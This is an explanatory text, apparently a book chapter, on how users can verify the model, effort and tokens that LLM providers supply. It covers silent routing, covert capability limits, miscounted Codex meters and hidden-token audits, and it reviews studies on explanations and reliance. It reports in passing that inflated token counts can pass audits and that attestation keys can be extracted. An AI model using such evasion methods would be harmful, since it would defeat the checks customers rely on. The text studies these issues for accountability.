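People who use a commercial language model usually depend on its provider to tell them how much computation went into an answer. The provider may report which model answered, its effort setting and how many tokens it used. This information is useful, but being able to check it also matters, because providers make mistakes and save money whenever they supply less computation than customers expect.

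### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. It was a group of models behind a router, a program that decided which of them would answer each message, though many users assumed it was a single model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, lists fast models, slower ones that reasoned before answering, and smaller versions of both. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", and with the router users no longer had to choose a model.

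The router also let OpenAI ration its computing power. When many people share the same processors, sending a message to a small model leaves more capacity for everyone else.

GPT-5's router failed for part of launch day. Altman wrote the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some questions that needed a reasoning model did not reach one, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. Users saw only the bad answers, including simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. A paying customer who knew the cause could have selected GPT-5 Thinking manually, but a wrong answer from the best model looks much like one from a weaker substitute.

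Some people suspected OpenAI of steering expensive questions to cheap models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, told Goldman that the router probably sent parts of the same question to different models, but could not confirm it.

Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Within days, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and could hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had answered. Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary", but he didn't describe the boundary, so users still couldn't find out why a question had gone to the fast model instead of the reasoning one.

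OpenAI later reduced the router's role. In December 2025 it stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports. By late 2026 most paying users were choosing a thinking level themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers the levels from Instant to Extra High, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra powers Pro. ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. It moves subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance. For people who reach an ordinary thinking limit, the page specifies only that ChatGPT may continue with another available model.

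### Switching models for safety

Providers also switch models when a request looks sensitive or dangerous. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sent individual messages in emotional conversations to a different model. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025), so users would learn of a switch only if they suspected one and asked.

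*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum post, describes a switch that a programmer noticed in February 2026. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had become slower and felt different during the afternoon, so the programmer suspected a switch and turned on detailed logging, which showed that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. The likely reason appears in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which says that when traffic resembles hacking, automated monitors send it to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote that page, only a test version of one Codex program displayed a notice about this, and OpenAI planned to add notices elsewhere within days.

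Anthropic was more open about most of these switches when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that it would tell users every time.

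Anthropic treated requests about building advanced AI models differently. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It had disclosed the practice in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. In effect, it gave a global explanation but no local ones, so a researcher who had read the paragraph still couldn't tell whether a particular poor answer had been weakened. After a day of protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

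Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules. In Claude's own apps, users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Companies that use Claude through its programming interface (API) have to set up switching themselves, so they presumably decide what their own customers see.

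Switching models also affects the bill. If a classifier blocks a request before any output appears, Anthropic charges for the request when the topic is biology, copying the model or advanced AI development, but not when it is cybersecurity. If the classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far. The customer then pays separately for the replacement answer, at the weaker model's rates.

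These labels are better than no disclosure, but they come from the company that switched the models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether an answer under the Fable name came from Fable 5 or a lesser model.

### Effort settings that changed

A provider can reduce how long a model thinks without changing the model's name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which users choose when they want more thinking than usual. Those users got less thinking than before under the same label for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the old level on 4 February and recorded the mistake in that day's entry in its *Model Release Notes*.

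Anthropic published a longer account of a similar episode in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool:

- On 4 March 2026 it lowered the default effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude seemed forgetful, and users' allowances may have run out faster. The fix came on 10 April.
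- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. One later test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Goldman's 2026 article describes Anthropic's changes to Claude Code as quiet. That is only partly fair, since a message inside the program had explained the new default. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it more prominent, which suggests that disclosing a setting doesn't ensure people act on it. The bug was different because Anthropic didn't know about it. The company's own tests and everyday use didn't at first reproduce what customers were reporting, and it took more than a week to find the cause.

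Fortune (2026) quotes the head of Claude Code as saying that in February the model had also begun to adjust how much it reasoned about each task. A user who noticed shorter reasoning in March could therefore have been seeing the effect of the new default, the model's own adjustment or an easier question.

Effort labels don't have a fixed meaning. OpenAI warns in its release notes that thinking times are not comparable between models and that it adjusts them periodically. In July 2026 one of its executives said the company was experimenting with different amounts of reasoning, according to Android Authority. The following month, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a slider that lets customers set how much thought goes into each response. OpenAI decides how much computation each slider position uses.

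Customers can do some checking themselves by putting the same fifty questions to a model every week and recording its scores, response times and reported tokens. They might have noticed the lower Extended setting in January this way, but they would not have learned the cause. They would probably also have missed a problem that affects only sessions left idle for an hour.

### Meters that counted wrongly

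Subscribers to Codex get a usage allowance instead of a bill for each token. In 2026 OpenAI found several errors in how it used up or counted that allowance.

In June some Codex customers lost a whole allowance after one message. OpenAI found that Codex had been reviewing code too often in the background and starting unnecessary subtasks. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese report *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), the usage display also listed some background work under the wrong model and wrongly counted requests that OpenAI had held back or that had never finished.

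In August OpenAI announced fixes for eight more kinds of fault. Codex sometimes kept working after reaching the user's goal, or kept retrying a broken tool, and in some cases this alone used 15 to 70 per cent of a week's allowance. 凤凰网's *OpenAI要给Codex、ChatGPT Work付费用户集体回血了* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the fixes to make allowances last 10 to 50 per cent longer.

The two kinds of fault call for different checks. An audit of token counts could catch the display listing work under the wrong model, because the number shown was false. It could not catch the fault that made Codex retry a broken tool, since Codex did use those tokens and an accurate meter would have shown a large number even though the work was useless.

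The errors did not always favour OpenAI. In November it emailed customers to say that it had been counting too little usage for some GPT-6.2 requests, and that they would now reach their limits sooner at the same price. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) notes that the email gave no figures. Errors in both directions look more like carelessness than a plan to overcharge, but without figures, a subscriber can't check whether the correction was the right size.

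### Paying for hidden reasoning

Customers who pay by the token may not see most of what they buy. Providers commonly hide a model's full reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it, and show only the answer or a summary, but they still charge for the hidden tokens.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the usage record for one short mathematics question to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model produced 2,950 tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning and 326 were the answer. At $50 per million output tokens, Fable 5's launch price, these would cost about 15 cents, including 13 cents for the hidden reasoning. A much larger job, an evaluation of OpenAI's o3, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

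Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit that keeps most of the reasoning secret. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. It also uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. The audit works as follows:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks. For each token, it makes a fingerprint from the embedding of the token and the embedding of the block around it.
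2. It hashes every fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. It gives this last hash, called the root, to an independent auditor.
3. The customer picks some blocks and some tokens within them at random. The provider supplies their fingerprints, along with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root.
4. If the auditor arrives at the same root, the fingerprints belong to the set that the provider committed to at the start.
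5. Two small neural networks then judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

The tree of hashes makes each check short. A tree for 2,624 tokens would have 4,096 places at the bottom, including blank ones, and twelve levels of pairing, so the auditor needs only twelve other hashes to check one token. These checks can expose a provider that reports more tokens than it committed to. They can't expose one that adds filler before it builds the tree, which the relevance check is meant to catch.

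Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which is public, after adding various kinds of filler to it. CoIn detected up to 94.7 per cent of the inflated counts, but detection fell to 40.1 per cent when only a tenth of the tokens were forged. Repeated audits would help catch these small forgeries. If five independent audits each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a forgery, at least one would catch it about 92 per cent of the time. But more audits would also make an honest provider more likely to fail one by accident.

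CoIn needs the provider's cooperation at every audit. Wang and colleagues designed PALACE to work from the prompt, the answer and the reported count alone. PALACE is a small language model that estimates how many hidden tokens an answer required. In training, it makes a prediction ŷ for an example whose true count is y, and receives the reward

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}\right)$$

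A prediction of 2,400 for a true count of 3,000 is off by a fifth and scores 0.8. PALACE has separate adjustments for subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine, and a small router selects which one to use.

In the result that Wang and colleagues highlight, 63.81 per cent of PALACE's predictions came within 33 per cent of the true token count, while none of the simpler methods they tested reached 50 per cent. That is still too imprecise to check one bill. If PALACE predicts 2,400 tokens, any true count from about 1,800 to 3,600 would be within that margin, and more than a third of predictions miss by more. Over thousands of answers, random errors should partly cancel, so a large discrepancy in the total would be more suspicious than one in a single answer. PALACE also has to learn from examples of complete reasoning that the provider supplies.

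Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that providers can pass such audits with inflated token counts, because the audits depend on evidence from the provider. An audit with a high detection rate against fillers chosen by researchers may therefore offer little protection against a dishonest provider. By contrast, anyone can check a solver's proof certificate without trusting the solver.

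### Evidence the provider doesn't control

Hoque and colleagues name three ways to remove this dependence. One is to run the model on attested hardware. The chip keeps the program in a protected area, records exactly which program it has loaded, and signs that record with a key from the chip's manufacturer. If the program also counts the tokens and signs the total, a customer can check that the count came from that program.

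This is the cheapest option for a provider that already has suitable chips. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent on Nvidia's H100 chips for typical language-model queries. But somebody still has to inspect the counting program, and customers have to trust the chip. In 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from protected processors, with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. A provider has physical access to its own machines, so attestation is weakest against the party it is supposed to check.

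A provider could instead give a cryptographic proof of inference. It would first publish a code that commits it to a particular set of model weights without revealing them. For each answer, it would then produce a short proof that those weights generated the output, which a customer could check without seeing the weights or the hidden reasoning. These proofs are slow to make. zkLLM, which Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to make one for a model with 13 billion parameters, though checking it was quick. Methods may have improved since, but the largest commercial models are far bigger. Proving a random sample of answers would be more practical than proving all of them.

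Alternatively, a third party could run the model again. The auditor would need the weights and the hidden reasoning, and would check that the model was likely to produce each token given the ones before it. This should cost less than generating the text, because a model can process existing text all at once but has to write new text one token at a time. Anthropic's launch prices for Fable 5, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, give a rough idea of the difference. At those prices, rechecking one answer in a hundred would add about 0.2 per cent to the cost of generating them all.

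The larger obstacle is secrecy, because the weights are among a provider's most valuable possessions. The auditor would also have to tolerate small rounding differences between machines. Still, re-execution by a trusted auditor seems the most realistic choice for large customers, who could demand it in a contract.

All three methods could establish that a particular model really produced 2,624 hidden tokens, but not that the question needed so many. A provider that trained its model to produce unnecessary tokens would still pass all three.

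### Energy per prompt

In August 2025 Google announced that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. The figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. It excludes training, data storage, the user's own device and the internet connection outside Google's data centres. Google calculated that counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

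A median describes a typical prompt but doesn't show how much energy the most demanding ones use. Suppose nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one that requires long reasoning uses 24. The median is 0.24, but the average is about 2.6. Google's figure is a reasonable guide to an everyday question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. The figure also excludes pictures and video.

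Other companies have given figures that are hard to compare with Google's. In June 2025 Altman said that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't specify what that included. In July 2025 the French company Mistral estimated that a 400-token answer from its Large 2 model caused emissions equivalent to 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide. Mistral worked with a consultancy and the French environment agency, and other specialists reviewed the study, so its estimate had more outside scrutiny than Altman's. Google explained its method in much more detail than Altman did, but outsiders don't have the measurements needed to repeat the calculation.

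Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public and measure the electricity it uses. The measurement applies to that machine and workload, but a commercial service may use much less energy per answer because it processes many people's requests together.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to document the computing resources used for training and the model's energy consumption. If they don't know the consumption, they may estimate it from the computing resources. The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025, with an exemption for many free and open-source ones. Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, so a regulator can ask how a provider reached its estimate. Providers don't have to publish the documentation, and the separate information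 they owe to companies that build on their models doesn't have to include energy. These rules therefore give customers no right to a figure for the energy used to produce an answer.

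## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on a system correctly

A customer who learns that a weaker model answered a question still has to decide whether to believe the answer. A doctor reading MYCIN's rules or a loan officer looking at a feature attribution faces the same decision. Even a faithful explanation can make their decisions worse. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups do.

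### Counting right and wrong reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a program recommends approving or refusing 100 loan applications, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A loan officer who sees only the recommendations responds like this:

| | Officer follows | Officer overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right (80)** | 68 | 12 (under-reliance) |
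| **Program wrong (20)** | 6 (over-reliance) | 14 |

Because there are only two options, overruling a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. The officer therefore makes 68 + 14 = 82 right decisions, two more than the program would make alone.

Suppose the program adds explanations that the officer finds convincing. The officer follows 72 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects only 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 72 + 6 = 78 decisions are right. Under-reliance has fallen from 15 to 10 per cent of the right recommendations, but over-reliance has risen from 30 to 70 per cent of the wrong ones. The officer agrees with the program more often and would probably give it a higher trust rating, but is less accurate than the program alone, which is right 80 times.

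To test whether people rely on a system correctly, researchers have to include wrong advice in the experiment and record what people do with it. Trust questionnaires and counts of how often people agree with the system can't measure this.

### Pricing apartments with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the loan score, was a weighted sum. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants could see the weights (a clear model), while others saw only the inputs and the prediction (an opaque one). The two-input and eight-input versions made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments,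 so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, everyone priced twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. This let the researchers measure separately how well people understood the model and how they used it.

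People who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque model with eight inputs. Having any model made people's estimates more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

The last two apartments were designed to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms in the three-bathroom apartment raised its predicted price by $700,000. People with a clear model could have worked this out from the weights, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction for that apartment than people with an opaque model did.

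A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices did not cause them.

In the first experiment, participants said they were slightly more confident in the clear two-input model than in the opaque eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That difference didn't show in their behavior, since their estimates were equally far from both models' predictions. The second experiment didn't reproduce the difference in confidence.

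In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw a model, then revised their estimates. This made it possible to calculate the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the revised estimate. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.3 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has given the advice a weight of 0.75. The clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input model received about the same weight. This time, though, people with clear models were no worse at correcting the large errors.

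Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the change. Pricing an apartment first may have made people look at it properly before a display full of numbers distracted them. Alternatively, the earlier experiments may have misled people shown clear models by leaving their guess of the model's prediction on the screen, because an accurate guess for the odd apartments was far too high a price.

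The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guess. People with a clear model again did worse on the odd apartments, so the guess can't have been the whole cause. Half the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people depart further from the inflated predictions, and among those who saw it, results for clear and opaque models did not differ significantly. This supports the idea that the weights had drawn people's attention away from the apartment.

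Seeing the weights therefore made people worse at catching large errors in three of the four experiments, and a one-line warning largely removed the problem. The weights did help the researchers, who were looking for the model's flaws rather than pricing one apartment after another. They designed the traps after noticing how much the model added for a bathroom.

### Explanations that persuade either way

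Many experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they got 51 per cent right alone and 75 per cent right with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone got 87 per cent. In such a task, even a meaningless explanation will raise people's accuracy if it makes them agree with the AI more often.

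Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

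On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84. People who saw the recommendation and its confidence got 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words got 88. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to ignore it.

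For the LSAT, one of the researchers took explanations of the right answers from a preparation book, shortened them, and wrote arguments of similar tone and length for the wrong answers. One group saw the argument for the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, an argument for its second choice. Of this group, 63 per cent agreed that the AI's help was useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Ye and Johnson's auditors also became more willing to accept an expert system's conclusions when it explained them, but the LSAT result is a reason not to take that as evidence of better judgement.

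### Making the answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit, so they don't inevitably rely too much on an AI that explains itself. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a person has to read a passage of text to judge an argument about it.

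Suppose someone has noticed that an AI is wrong one time in five, and that a careful check always finds the right answer. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes.

To test this, the researchers had 731 people solve mazes, each with four possible exits. With only two, someone who guessed at random would agree with half of the AI's wrong answers and seem to be over-relying on it. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

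On 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On 50 by 50 mazes, which are slow to solve by eye, it reduced over-reliance, and people chose the right exit more often. Writing out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation. Raising the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

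In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an AI's answer when they can see that it is wrong.

Unlike most explanations, the ones in the maze task let people verify the AI's answer. A path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it, much as a solver's proof certificate proves its answer. Someone who reads in a list of weights that a bathroom adds $350,000 knows how the model reached its price, but not whether the price is right. The maze results therefore show what explanations can do when they expose every error, and they may not apply to explanations that only describe a model.

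### Plans and schedules

Some explanations of plans also contain facts that people can use directly. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of why a plan can't meet every goal. Participants chose some goals, a planner produced a plan that met them, and participants revised their choice. Half of them could also ask why the plan missed a certain goal. The answer listed what they would have to give up to meet it. For example, shopping before sports would leave no time to take the child to music school.

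These answers came from minimal conflict sets, which the program had calculated in advance. The researchers used three planning problems, each with 100 participants:

| Problem | Goals | Minimal conflict sets | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family errands | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Delivering packages with limited fuel | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes onwards |
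| Collecting data with a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a larger bonus for a plan with more points, so the study measured the quality of their choices as well as their opinions. On average, the group with explanations found better plans in all three problems. In the rover problem, the most complex, participants who had already used the tool on another problem generally did better than newcomers.

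The researchers excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question but had no equivalent way to remove uninterested people from the other group, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Eifler and colleagues also note that, because the points were fixed, an algorithm could have found the best plan by itself. Real users may not know how much each goal is worth to them until they see what they would have to give up for it.

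Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, measured opinions only. Their program schedules a home battery and appliances so as to minimise the electricity bill. A user can ask for the washing machine to run at another time, and the program shows the new schedule and how many pence it would add. Sixty-three people with this feature and 65 without it rated the schedules of two fictional households, Alice's and Bob's, from 1 to 7:

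| Rating | With explanations | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: easy to understand | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
| Alice: satisfied | 5.72 | 5.34 | 0.033 |
| Alice: helpful | 5.94 | 5.57 | 0.029 |
| Bob: easy to understand | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |
| Bob: satisfied | 5.63 | 5.02 | 0.010 |
| Bob: helpful | 5.58 | 5.20 | 0.076 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, explanations significantly increased satisfaction with both schedules and perceived helpfulness for Alice's schedule, but did not significantly improve understanding of either. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in favour of explanations. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and only the result for satisfaction with Bob's schedule would stay below 0.05.

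The program also required people with explanations to ask at least five questions about each household, and they typically spent 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the others. Some of their satisfaction may have come from trying alternatives and finding them more expensive, which would be a good reason to be satisfied. But everyone saw only schedules that the planner had calculated to be the cheapest, so the study can't show whether explanations would have helped people reject a bad one.

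Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, studied the EXPRES system at the bank J.P. Morgan, where employees had to share a limited number of desks. If Edith asks for a desk on Thursday and doesn't get one, EXPRES looks for preferences of equal or higher rank that explain why each desk went to someone else. It might tell her that three of the five desks went to people who needed a minimum number of days in the office, one to someone with a meeting and one to a member of a working group.

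Ten employees who had made schedules with the tool took about three minutes to write such an explanation by hand, while EXPRES took less than a second. The researchers then showed 28 other employees three explanations from EXPRES and three written by people, and asked them to choose the three most satisfying. Explanations from EXPRES received 55 of the 84 choices in one scenario and 51 in the other.

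That is evidence of which explanations people like. Pozanco and colleagues didn't test understanding, and they left to future research whether explanations make people more satisfied with their schedules. Seventeen of the 28 employees chose a handwritten explanation that contained little more than the fact that too many people had asked for Thursday. EXPRES can also offer several explanations for the same schedule. For example, it can attribute a colleague's desk to her working group and leave out a confidential meeting. We can't tell from an employee's preference for one of these explanations which reason determined the schedule.

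### Trust and performance across many studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability would therefore account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the correlation can't show whether the trust was warranted.

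Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined performance instead, in 27 papers on tasks with right and wrong answers. People who had an AI's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) better than people with no help. The average person with advice and explanations therefore did better than about 70 per cent of people with no help.

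That figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. When everyone had the advice and only some had explanations, the explanations added 0.09, which means the average person with explanations did better than about 54 per cent of those without them. On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where accuracy varied by five or six percentage points from person to person, an effect of that size would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point.

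Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effects of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

Converting the correlation with trust to the same scale as the effect on performance allows a rough comparison of the two meta-analyses. If the correlation of 0.196 came from comparing two groups of equal size, it would correspond to about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the effect on performance. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but explanations seem to raise trust more than they improve decisions.

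Overall accuracy can stay the same because explanations had no effect, or because they helped people when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as on the LSAT. So Haag's small average also doesn't mean that explanations rarely change what people do. Future studies should report results separately for right and wrong advice.

Conversational explanations may have the same problem. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that people could question about an AI's advice. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to give up a wrong answer when its advice was right, but less likely to keep a right answer when its advice was wrong. The researchers concluded that the benefit and the harm cancelled out. Atf and Lewis concentrated on AI that doesn't generate text, so their average may not apply to explanations written by language models. The LSAT result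 is a worrying precedent for those explanations because a language model can argue fluently for either answer.

Showing an AI's confidence is a simpler option. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports that confidence figures can guide how much people rely on an AI, provided the figures are well calibrated. Good calibration means that when an AI reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's poorly calibrated confidence figures before using them.

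### Which explanations improved decisions

Explanations improved decisions mainly when they gave people a fact about the problem that they could check or use. The highlighted path showed whether an exit was reachable, and the conflict sets showed which errands were incompatible. The warning about bathrooms worked the same way, although it didn't explain the model. Weights and highlighted words, which describe how a model reached its answer, helped little on average.

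This differs slightly from Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, which concerns effort. The clear model with two inputs took little effort to read, but reading it didn't show people whether the price was right. This also supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation can help people without being faithful, since a program that guessed the exit and then drew a path to it would have helped just as much.

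Not all the results fit. Conflict sets gave no significant advantage in the rover problem, where they were most numerous, and highlighted paths didn't reduce over-reliance in the medium mazes. In the third apartment experiment, the clear models did no harm. Haag suggests that an explanation works when its form suits the task. This could explain almost any mix of results unless researchers specify in advance which forms suit which tasks.

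Most participants were also paid volunteers who used an unfamiliar system for less than an hour, unlike the Perseverance planners who tested Crosscheck every week. Experience may affect how much explanations help. On the rover problem in Eifler and colleagues' study, explanations helped people who had used the tool before more than they helped the whole group, but there were too few of these people to be sure.
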